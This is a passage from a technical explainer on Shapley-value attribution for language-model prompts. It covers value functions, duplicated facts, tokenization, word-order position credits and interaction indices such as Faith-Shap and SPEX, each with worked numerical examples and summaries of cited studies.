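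A second experiment is harder to interpret. Frye and colleagues adjusted a network that predicts people's incomes so that changing the "sex" input alone had little effect. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the people. Its interventional credit for sex was zero, while its conditional credit stayed about the same. They conclude that the interventional method hides a bias. But the zero is also correct, since the network no longer relies on that input. An auditor would want to know this, and also that the network must be getting the same information from other inputs.

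They also show what conditional credits measure when a model is very good. If its outputs approach the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ of the answer $y$, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)\to p(y\mid x_S).$$

The formula no longer contains the model. Conditional credits therefore describe how well each word predicts the correct answer, and any other model with the same outputs on real data would get the same credits. In the city example, each word gets a credit of 0.25 whether the model uses only "Hong" or only "Kong", although the two models give opposite answers for "Hong Ababa".

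Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between conditional and interventional credits depends on the purpose. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional credits found more of the 40 than interventional ones did. This suits a biologist who cares about the genes rather than the particular model. For loan applicants, they recommend interventional credits, because setting the inputs those credits ranked highest to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default faster than using the conditional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed because their loan model was linear in the log-odds, and in such a model an input's interventional credit is exactly the change in log-odds that setting the input to its average reverses.

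Prompt sensitivity concerns what a particular model does when its input changes, so intervention is the better starting point. Frye and colleagues' objection still matters, because few users would type "Hong Ababa". The best compromise is probably to intervene with replacements and units that keep the text close to what a person might write.

### When the model can guess the missing word

The two functions are harder to tell apart in a language model. Given a question about Hong Kong with "Kong" deleted, the model may answer as if the word were still there. Suppose the probability of "Asia" is 50% with neither word, 90% with "Hong" alone, and 100% with "Kong" alone or with both. The credits are then 0.2 for "Hong" and 0.3 for "Kong".

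A conditional function would give these same credits to the earlier model, which reads only the second word, if "Kong" followed "Hong" 90% of the time. Here, though, the analyst deleted text instead of sampling likely words, and the model itself predicted what was missing. The objection that conditional credits can reward an unused word doesn't apply, because adding "Hong" to the empty prompt changes this model's output. But that doesn't show that the model relies on "Hong" in the full prompt, where removing it doesn't change the output.

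It is tempting to use the language model itself to fill the gaps, since it already assigns probabilities to text. For a gap at the end this is easy. For a gap with text $\ell$ on the left and $r$ on the right, the probability of a candidate token $w$ is

$$P(w\mid \ell,r)=\frac{P(\ell,w,r)}{\sum_{w'}P(\ell,w',r)}.$$

An ordinary model predicts from left to right, so it must rescore the text after a gap for each candidate token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one gap has 100,000 candidates and two gaps have ten billion combinations. Sampling reduces the computation. A model trained to predict masked words can also propose candidates directly, but then the credits depend partly on the probabilities that this second model assigns.

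### A repeated instruction

Dependence causes problems even when every text in the calculation is ordinary. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds two instructions, "Answer in one word" (A) and "Use capital letters" (B). The score, the log-odds of the answer "PARIS", is 0 without the instructions, 2 with either one alone, and 6 with both. Each instruction contributes 2 when added first and 4 when added second, so each gets the average, 3, as its credit.

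Now add C, an exact repeat of B, and suppose the model follows an instruction given twice just as it follows one given once. The full prompt still scores 6, but the credits change:

| | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repeat | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| With the repeat | 10/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |

A now has two and a half times as much credit as B, although the model responds to both instructions as before. Adding the credits of B and C doesn't restore the original 3.

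This happens because A contributes 2 if it joins before every copy of B, and 4 otherwise. A joins first in half of the orders with one copy of B but in only a third with two copies, so it makes the larger contribution more often. With $m$ copies, its credit is $(2+4m)/(m+1)$. For nine copies, A's credit is 3.8, while each copy of B gets about 0.24.

The total for B and C changes because instructions A and B reinforce each other. If A and B together had scored 4 instead of 6, the repeat would have split B's credit of 2 into 1 and 1 and left A's credit unchanged. A repeat can also raise the total. If A alone, B alone and both together each scored 1, B would get 1/2 without the repeat, and B and C would get 2/3 in total with it.

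Kumar and colleagues use the conditional function to make this argument about data with a redundant column. They show that two models that behave identically on real data can get different credits depending on whether the analyst counts the redundant column as a player, so two fairness audits of the same system could disagree. One proposed fix, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), averages over only some joining orders. Another, in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), gives each player its largest marginal contribution. A and B would each get 4 with or without the repeat, but with the repeat the credits would sum to 12 for a prompt that scores 6.

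The simplest fix is to treat B and C as one player. Each instruction then gets a credit of 3 again. The three-player credits are calculated correctly, since either copy of B can be dropped if the other stays. They mislead only a reader who takes them to measure the importance of the instructions' content.

Repeated facts are common in real prompts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) examined questions about long documents and found that for about one in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passages marked as evidence. For financial reports, the share was about half. They then selected questions where such a copy was in the model's input and hid first the marked passage, then every copy. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when the marked passage was hidden, and 53% when every copy was hidden. Across four models, 41 to 56%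 of the correct answers stayed correct without the marked passage but not when every copy was hidden. A leave-one-out test would have rated those passages unimportant. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When the marked passage had copies, it got about a third of the credit that comparable passages without copies got, and all the copies together got about as much as one such passage. These averages show that credit gets divided among copies in practice, but they are too rough to show a shift like the one from 3 to 8/3, because ContextCite doesn't compute Shapley values and its rankings were only moderately stable.

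A fixed cutoff can miss a fact when several passages repeat it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) labels a passage as a source of the answer if it has at least an average share of the credit. Suppose three of four passages repeat the same fact and split 60% of the credit equally. Each has 20%, which is below the 25% cutoff, so none counts as a source.

Grouping copies requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model check whether other passages stated the same fact, and hiding the passages it accepted had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies they knew of. But across whole documents, the method found only about half of the pages with copies. Matching numbers and phrases without this check hid three times as much of the page, because a figure such as "41%" can mean something different elsewhere. Documents retrieved for one query cause a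 similar difficulty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) assumes in one step that they are independent, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic because their contents tend to overlap.

### Tokens, words and sentences

Splitting a word into tokens changes credit for the same reason. Suppose a support model offers compensation only if a message contains both "refund" and "unauthorized", and the score is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If the players are words, these two get 1/2 each. If the players are tokens, and "unauthorized" is split into "un", "author" and "ized", all three of which are required, then "refund" and each of the three pieces get 1/4. The credit for "refund" falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the total for "unauthorized" rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

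Sundararajan and Najmi split each numerical input's change from its baseline to its actual value into many small steps and treat every step as a player. They show that if the model is smooth, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps get smaller.

Two language models with different tokenizers therefore define different games on the same text. They may respond identically to every message even though "refund" gets 1/2 in one and 1/4 in the other. Adding up the token credits within each word doesn't solve this, because "unauthorized" then gets 1/2 in one model and 3/4 in the other. The analyst has to define common players, such as words, and run both models again with whole words present or absent. Using whole words also avoids prompts that contain only "un" and "ized". *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests that very fine tokenization may make it harder to recover reliable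 explanations from a limited number of runs, but leaves the experiments to future work.

The same distinction applies to sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores a sentence by adding up its tokens' credits. The sentence scores still add up to the same total, but each one isn't the credit the sentence would get as a single player. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adds up only the positive credits, so a passage whose words all count against the answer gets zero. With "very good" as the baseline, the phrase "not bad" would score 0 under this rule instead of −2.

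Larger units have clear advantages when words only make sense together. If "Hong Kong" is one player, replacing it with "Addis Ababa" can't produce a coalition containing "Hong Ababa". If each sentence is one player, a five-sentence prompt has 32 coalitions, few enough to run them all, and each is made of complete sentences. Sentences are also the natural unit for asking which instruction mattered, and documents are the natural unit for asking which source mattered.

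Enouen and colleagues saved time by looking for important words only inside large units with a lot of credit, but this approach can miss important words. *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a method for long prompts, proves that if the answer requires all of certain texts, or if any one of them is enough, a group containing one of those texts always has positive credit. The proof doesn't cover texts that work against each other. If one sentence in a paragraph raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the paragraph can get zero credit, and a search that drops low-scoring groups would discard both sentences without testing them separately.

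The way an analyst groups words also affects the credit each word gets. If three words are all needed for a score of 1, each gets 1/3. If the first two are grouped as a phrase, the phrase and the third word get 1/2 each, and dividing the phrase's share equally gives each of its words 1/4. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same arithmetic to criticize Deep SHAP, which works through a network layer by layer, because its credits depend on which two inputs the network combines first.

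Words are still the right players when the question is about a single word, such as whether the "not" in "Do not share the password" affected the model's output. If the whole sentence is one player, the method compares a prompt that has the rule with one that lacks it. It tests the prompt "Do share the password" only if the players are smaller than the sentence.

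## Word order

The Shapley value averages over the orders in which players join, but every calculation so far has kept the prompt's words in the order the user typed them.

### Joining order and text order

In a hypothetical example, two models receive the prompt "Hong Kong", and a blank replaces any word that is removed. The strict model outputs 1 for "Hong Kong" and 0 for anything else. The loose model outputs 1 for both "Hong Kong" and "Kong Hong", and 0 for anything else. Both models output 0 for the empty prompt, 0 for either word alone and 1 for the full prompt, so each word has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both. The Shapley values don't distinguish the models because calculating them doesn't involve running either model on "Kong Hong".

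Position can still affect the credits when the text order is fixed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* treats retrieved documents, but not their positions, as players and always lists the documents present from most to least relevant. If the top document is absent, the second moves into first place. A model that relies heavily on whatever comes first will then use the second document differently, and the formula assigns that change to the top document.

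### Players for positions

Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, proposed giving positions their own credit. A text of $n$ words becomes a game with $2n$ players, one for each word's presence and one for its position. The value of a coalition comes from three steps:

1. Replace every word whose presence player is absent.
2. Rearrange at random the words whose position players are absent.
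3. Run the model, and average the score over several replacements and arrangements.

The ordinary Shapley formula then divides the score among the $2n$ players, so all four axioms still hold. If the position players are always present, they get zero and the words get their usual Shapley values.

For "Hong Kong", removing one position player changes nothing, because only one place is left for its word. If both position players are absent, the words are put in random order, which is correct half the time. The strict model's value is therefore 1 if both words and at least one position are present, 1/2 if both words are present without either position, and 0 otherwise. Each word gets 11/24 and each position gets 1/24. In the loose model, each word gets 1/2 and the positions get 0.

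The method separates the two models, but 1/24 is a small credit for a position in a model that accepts only one order. It is small because shuffling two words often restores their original order by chance. This rarely happens in longer texts, and Lu and Datta expect positions to get nearly all the credit if a model can't use rearranged text at all. That is true if the answer depends on only one of the $n$ words, since the positions then get $n/(n+1)$ of the total. If the model also needs every word, the words get half.

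The absolute and relative versions disturb word order differently. Suppose the text is "a b c d", all four words are present, and position players are present only for "a" and "b". The absolute version keeps "a" first and "b" second, so only "c" and "d" can trade places. The relative version keeps "a" and "b" next to each other but lets the pair move, which also allows "c a b d" and "c d a b". The absolute version gives a position credit if the word's exact place matters, and the relative version does so if the word's place relative to other words matters.

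### What the position credits found in older models

Lu and Datta first tested the method on small networks that had learned known rules about sequences of eight symbols. One network detected a repeated symbol at the start, another detected two identical neighbours anywhere, and a third detected any repeat at all. For the sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, all three output "yes". Ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three, with equal credit for the first two symbols and none for the rest.

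The absolute version also gave credit to the first two positions in the first two networks, but not in the third. The relative version distinguished between the first two networks. In the network that required the repeat to be at the start, it spread credit over all eight positions, because moving almost anything pushed the pair away from the start. In the network that detected neighbours, the credit stayed on the pair.

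On LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one symbol at a time, the absolute credits had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct answer, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values. The lower score reflects only missing position entries. Eight of the correct answer's sixteen entries were for positions, which ordinary Shapley values lack, so Lu and Datta filled those in with zeros. A perfect set of word credits with zeros for the positions would score 0.65 on each of the first two rules and 1 on the third, an average of 0.77. On the word entries alone, both methods scored 0.99.

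The next test used BERT, a language model from 2018. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT tended to predict that it did whenever the two shared the same words. For example, it would accept that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors". The HANS test set was built to expose this error. Lu and Datta compared two versions of BERT trained to correct it. One was trained on extra pairs with inverted sentences, and the other was trained further on examples that a model without access to word order can't learn.

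Ordinary Shapley values made the two repairs look alike, since the shared words pushed much less towards "yes" in both. But the position credits, which count against "yes" when negative, summed to −0.60 in the original model, −0.58 after the first repair and −0.69 after the second. This suggested that the first repaired model had learned to rely less on shared words without becoming more sensitive to their order. Lu and Datta tested this by pairing each sentence with an exact copy of itself, so that "yes" was always correct. The first repaired model got 64% right and the second 94%. These accuracies are much stronger evidence than the 0.11 difference in credit that prompted the test.

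Lu and Datta also looked at negation. In "not bad", the positions of both words got high credit in all four models tested. In "not good", BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT gave the positions almost none, perhaps because "not" sounds negative wherever it appears. They therefore added phrases such as "not gonna lie" after "The movie is good", so that "not" follows "good" without negating it. Accuracy on the positive sentences fell to 85% for these two models and stayed at 100% for the other two. With a comma before the phrase, accuracy was at least 96% for all four.

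### The cost of shuffling

Doubling the number of players squares the number of coalitions. In the eight-symbol test, computing absolute credits for the LSTMs took about 2,425 evaluations per sequence, compared with 330 for ordinary credits. The twenty-word prompt from earlier would have forty players. With 400 shuffles of the joining order and the four random arrangements per coalition that Lu and Datta used, it would take about 62,000 runs instead of 7,602.

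In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed method that takes even more computation. It gives each item a credit for every place it could occupy, averaged over arrangements of the other items. The average over places measures the item's value, and the slope of a line fitted through the credits shows whether the item matters more early or late. An exact calculation covers every coalition in every arrangement, or 3.7 billion combinations for ten words, so they estimate the credits from samples.

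Their example is a sequence of three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and 0 otherwise, and gloves have value only as a matching pair. The sequence is therefore worth 0, as is any part of it kept in the same order, so all the ordinary Shapley values are zero. In a random arrangement, each hat follows the bag half the time. Averaging over all arrangements gives each hat a credit of 0.75 and the bag 2.25.

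Those credits sum to 4.5, the average value of all arrangements, although the actual sequence is worth 0. They show what the items could contribute in some order, but they don't divide up the score of the prompt the user typed. Lu and Datta's credits sum to that score, measured from a shuffled baseline.

Shuffling words also adds to the problem of unrealistic inputs. Lu and Datta note that "film the good very is" still sounds positive, so a sentiment model may still classify it correctly, whereas a model judging grammar has little usable information. A high position credit could mean that a model uses word order correctly, or just that it handles scrambled text badly. It is safer to shuffle units that a user could plausibly have ordered differently, such as answer options, documents or worked examples. Hill and colleagues shuffled the sentences of film reviews. Moving sentences according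 to their position credits hardly changed DistilBERT's predictions, so there was little order effect to explain.

### Joining from left to right

*Asymmetric Shapley values* changes the joining order and leaves the text order alone. It replaces the equal weights on the joining orders $\pi$ with weights $w(\pi)$ that the analyst chooses and that sum to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi(i))\bigr].$$

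Here $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of players that join before $i$. These credits satisfy every axiom except symmetry. Their purpose was to let analysts use knowledge about causes. If age affects education, for example, an analyst can let age join first, so that age also gets credit for what it reveals about education.

For recordings of brain activity, the paper allowed only chronological orderings of the time steps. The credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps, because later steps added little information beyond the earlier ones. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

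A language model reads from left to right, and attribution can add a prompt's words in the same order. *SPRM* (2026), which scores the steps in a model's reasoning, shows that when this is the only order used, the credit of step $t$ is the value of the first $t$ steps minus the value of the first $t-1$. For a prompt of $n$ words, this takes only $n+1$ runs. It also avoids gaps, because each coalition is the opening of the actual text.

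The drawback is that the last word to join gets all of a joint effect. In the original "not bad" example, "bad" joins last and gets the whole joint effect of +4, so its credit is +2 and "not" is left with −1. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens in general. If the target is the product of two independent inputs that average zero, the first input predicts nothing by itself, so the second gets all the credit even though both matter equally.

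Reading direction doesn't justify that division, because the model predicts its answer after the whole prompt, when it can use every word. The credits can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In the earlier example, the instructions "Answer in one word" and "Use capital letters" each score 2 alone, and they score 6 together. The first gets a credit of 2 and the second gets 4. If the user swaps the instructions and all the scores stay the same, the credits swap too. The method therefore changes the credits even when order has no effect on the scores, and it still has no player that could receive credit for a real order effect.

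Left-to-right credits are a good way to show how a prediction develops as the prompt goes on. However, if a prompt ends with "Answer with A or B:", the model is unlikely to produce a letter before reading those words, so they may receive most of the credit. Keeping them in every coalition avoids this, but the coalitions are then no longer prefixes of the prompt.

### Order effects in newer models

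In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the position of the correct option affects accuracy. They ran the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with A as the correct answer to every question, then repeated this for B, C and D. When models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points, and models in a dedicated reasoning mode showed little bias. These English results may not hold in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning.

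To capture this effect, an attribution needs one player for each option's position in the list and another for its letter. The experiment always moved the two together, so a model that favours "A" would give the same results as one that favours the first option. Distinguishing them requires prompts in which the first option has a different letter.

Moving a whole block of the prompt can matter more. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on reading questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. Each token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so when the options come first, the model processes them without information from the passage. Ok and Lee confirmed this explanation by blocking attention from the options to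 the passage in the better order, which cut accuracy to 42.5%. In the worse order, repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the lost percentage points.

Ordinary attribution can detect this effect if the analyst runs it on both orders. Ok and Lee multiplied each embedding by its gradient and found that the passage received 80% of the attribution when it came first and 34% when it came last. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the passage was irrelevant to the question, when the model actually had trouble using it in that position.

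Effects were smaller for retrieved documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* placed the document containing the answer at five different positions among twenty. Accuracy varied by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in English and by 4.1 points on average across models and languages. It was usually lowest when the document was in the middle. An analyst can separate the effect of a document's content from that of its position by computing the credits under several document orders and comparing them.

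The evidence on premises is harder to use. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a 2024 study by Chen and others found performance drops of more than 30% when premises were out of their natural order, but the models it tested are now old. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting the more specific premise first usually helped when the prompt had no worked examples, but hurt GPT-4 Turbo. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on premises that were shuffled and partly reworded. On one set of problems, with the premises in the same order, accuracy was 90.5% or 82.8% depending on which premises were reworded. Wording alone can therefore make a large difference, so an attribution would need to treat the wording and position of each premise as separate players.

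The choice of score also affects what an attribution shows about word order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) compared 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems with shuffled rules. Models that solved more problems tended to have internal states that distinguished the orderings more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86, although the weakest of these was inconclusive after controlling for model size. An attribution that scored changes in the internal state could thus show a strong order effect in a model whose answers are correct in every order, whereas one that scored the answer would avoid this.

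The order of worked examples in a prompt can matter about as much as their content. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points when they reordered a set and 2.25 points when they swapped it for another. For GPT-5-nano, reordering had the larger effect. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that with many examples, order made little difference in classification but still mattered when the examples contained written reasoning.

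Averages can hide these effects too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) rearranged twelve examples and found no change in the model's average margin between labels, but on half of the individual prompts the margin moved by more than 1 in log-odds, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. Some parts of the network favoured late examples, and others counteracted this preference. When the researchers disabled the counteracting parts, the model preferred whichever label came last. In such a model, position credits averaged over many prompts could be close to zero, so an analyst has to compute them for the prompt in question.

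It makes sense to check whether order matters before adding position players, because testing a few shuffles of the options, documents or examples takes far less compute than evaluating thousands of coalitions. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) ran this check for an attribution that considers only which examples are included. The standard deviation of the loss across random orders was about 11% of the mean loss, which the researchers considered small enough to ignore. An analyst interested in only one alternative order can run that prompt and treat the rearrangement as a single edit.

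## Interactions between words

In the "not bad" example, the two words have a joint effect of +4, which the Shapley value splits between them. An interaction score measures that effect separately.

### Harsanyi dividends

The most direct interaction score is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of a group's value that its smaller subgroups don't account for:

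$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The dividend of two words is the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. For "not bad", this is 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. For three words, the formula also subtracts the dividends of the three pairs.

Dividends are the amounts $c$ in the elementary games from the uniqueness proof. The Shapley value therefore gives each player an equal share of every dividend it takes part in:

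$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a word does nothing alone but has a dividend of +6 with one word and −6 with another. Its Shapley value is 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for a word that never affects the score.

Dividends depend on the same choices as credits do. With "very good" as the baseline, the dividend of "not" and "bad" is 9 instead of 4. Changing the scale can even create an interaction. If two words each add 2 to the log-odds, whether alone or together, their dividend is zero on the log-odds scale. Starting from a probability of 50%, each word alone raises it to 88% and both together raise it to 98%, so their dividend on the probability scale is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

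The measured interaction also depends on how the analyst fills gaps. For the model that read only the second word of "Hong Kong", the pair's dividend is 0 under the interventional value function and −0.5 under the conditional one, so the conditional function gives an interaction with a word the model ignores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states more generally that one of the indices below can credit unused inputs if the analyst applies it to a conditional function.

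### Three indices, three answers

A fifty-word prompt has about a quadrillion dividends, so analysts usually report scores only for single words and pairs. They then have to decide how to account for the joint effects of larger groups, and three well-known indices treat these effects differently.

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's joint effect over the coalitions $T$ that might already be present:

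$$I(\{i,j\})=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$. In terms of dividends, a pair gets its own dividend, half of the dividend of every trio that contains it, a third of that of every group of four, and so on. Single words keep their Shapley values.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines the Shapley-Taylor index by adding the players, here words, in random order. If the analysis goes no further than pairs, each single word gets only its own dividend. Each pair gets its joint effect given the words added before either of its members, averaged over the orders. This splits every larger group's dividend equally among the pairs inside it.

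*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead scores words and pairs so that their sums predict the values of all coalitions as closely as possible. The fit uses weights based on the Shapley value and must be exact for the empty and full prompts. If only single words are scored, their scores are their Shapley values.

Take a game that is worth 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Its only dividend is 1, for the trio. The indices give:

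| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three satisfy group versions of the additivity, symmetry and null-player axioms. The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy completeness, because the Shapley values of the single words already add up to the total before the pair scores are included. Its extra axiom is recursion, under which a pair's score measures how much one word's presence changes the other's credit.

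The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies completeness but not recursion. *Technical Note* (2020) explains that, under the index's extra axiom, the joint effect of a large group adds nothing to the scores of its subgroups below the top size. The single words therefore get 0. Tsai and colleagues object that this favors the largest groups on the list over the smaller ones.

Faith-Shap keeps completeness without either extra axiom, and instead requires the closest fit. The drawback is that each word in the table gets −1/6, even though no word lowers the score in this game. These negative scores compensate for the pair scores, which alone would predict 1/2 for a prompt with two of the words, when the true value is 0.

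The four Shapley axioms allow only one attribution rule for single words, but many for interactions. Two indices can therefore score the interaction between the same two words as 1/2 and 1/3, even when the value function is fixed and every calculation is exact. All three indices give "not bad" an interaction of 4, but only because there is no third word. Even then, they assign different values to the single words. The first index gives +1 and 0, while the other two give −1 and −2.

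### Searching long prompts

A hundred-word prompt contains about 75 million groups of five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important ones without listing them all. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words, usually fewer than five.

SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. To get a group's coefficient, one adds the scores of all coalitions that contain an even number of the group's words, subtracts the scores of those that contain an odd number, and divides the result by the total number of coalitions. For "not" and "bad", this gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. The analyst can then convert the coefficients into dividends or any of the indices.

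Going through Fourier coefficients reduces the effect of noise. Computing a dividend for ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so independent errors of 0.1 in each typically build up to an error of 3.2. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so such errors shrink. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on dividends failed in practice because of noise.

SPEX then treats the search as the decoding of a message:

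1. Choose which words to mask according to an error-correcting code, and run the model on each masked prompt.
2. Combine the scores so that the coefficients add up in batches. Each batch can hold an enormous number of coefficients, but so few of them are large that many batches contain just one large coefficient.
3. Repeat this with shifted masks. Each shift keeps or flips the sign of that coefficient, depending on which words belong to its group, so the sequence of signs identifies the words.
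4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look for more.

With the main settings, this takes 27,648 runs for a prompt of 37 to 92 words and 43,008 for one of about a thousand. To measure accuracy, the researchers masked each text at random in 10,000 new ways and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the interactions predicted:

| Text | Single players | Pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
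| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

DistilBERT received the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters received the HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles. Dashes mark texts too long for the pairwise method. Shapley values did much worse than the other single-player scores, often with a negative $R^2$, but they are designed to divide one total rather than predict thousands of others.

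Random masking removes about half of the words. In a fifty-word prompt, only about two in a billion random masks leave 45 or more words in place. An $R^2$ of 0.93 therefore measures fit on text that is missing many of its words, and the errors could still be large near the prompt the user typed.

The individual findings are easier to judge. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair, while single-word methods give both words positive scores. The researchers also tried a trick version of the trolley problem, with the trolley heading *away* from the five people. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both mentions of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and the researchers suggest that these words trigger the answer to the familiar puzzle. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by replacing the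 trolley with another vehicle. They did run one direct test on the small Llama model. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a closing remark about not having stretched, and deleting the remark raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

On HotpotQA, SPEX's top interactions matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary more often than those of competing methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat list of sentences. The match shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it doesn't confirm that the model combines them as the interactions indicate.

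### Fewer runs, and one more assumption

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold at equal accuracy in two tests, one on film reviews and one on image captions. It masks words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's scores, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. The budgets ranged from two to eight times $n\log_2 n$, or about 560 to 2,260 runs for fifty words. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

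Decision trees learn well from so few runs if important groups of words contain important subgroups. To check whether they do, the researchers took the groups with the largest coefficients in 20 texts and captions and removed one word from each group. In more than 80% of cases, the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest.

A hierarchy of Fourier coefficients makes the search easier, but it isn't evidence that the smaller groups of words have effects of their own. In the game that requires all three words, the coefficients for the trio, the pairs, the single words and the empty set all have the same size, 1/8. The game is perfectly hierarchical by this measure, although no single word or pair has an effect on its own.

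The assumption fails when the output depends only on whether an odd or even number of a group's words is present. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that decision trees do poorly on such functions. Nested negations behave almost this way, since each "it is not true that" reverses the answer. In a prompt with several of them, SPEX might find an interaction that ProxySPEX misses.

### Measuring sensitivity with interactions

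Qin and colleagues used interactions to study prompt sensitivity. They put multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, into five templates that differed only in capital letters, separators and option markers, for example "Answers:" and "ANSWERS::". The players were the words of the question and its options, while the template stayed in place. The score was the log-odds of the correct letter against all other tokens. The question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs" and its four one-word options make 13 players, which requires 2^13 = 8,192 runs per template.

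A dividend works like a logical AND, because it counts only when the whole group is present. This makes it clumsy for describing redundancy. If "terrible" and "awful" each add 1 to the score alone but together add only 1, the dividends are 1, 1 and −1. The researchers therefore also allowed OR interactions, which count when at least one word of the group is present, so a single OR interaction of 1 covers this case. They split every score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimized the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions.

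Next, they rescaled the interactions so that the largest under each template had size 1, and called those above 0.1 salient. Since the question's words were the same under every template, they could compare each group with itself. They sorted the salient interactions into three classes:

- The sign reverses.
- The sign stays, but the size more than doubles or falls by more than half.
- The sign stays and the size is similar. Only these count as stable.

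When the model's answer differed between two templates, about 50% of the interactions reversed sign, 43 to 47% changed in size, and 3 to 7% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions were unstable.

Their metric, interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS), averages the relative change

$$\frac{|\tilde I_S-\tilde I'_S|}{\tfrac12\bigl(|\tilde I_S|+|\tilde I'_S|\bigr)}$$

over all groups that are salient under at least one of the two templates, and then over template pairs and questions. Here $\tilde I_S$ and $\tilde I'_S$ are a group's rescaled interactions under the two templates. In the example about eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.62 to 0.61, a relative change of about 0.03. That of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" moved from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2, the maximum.

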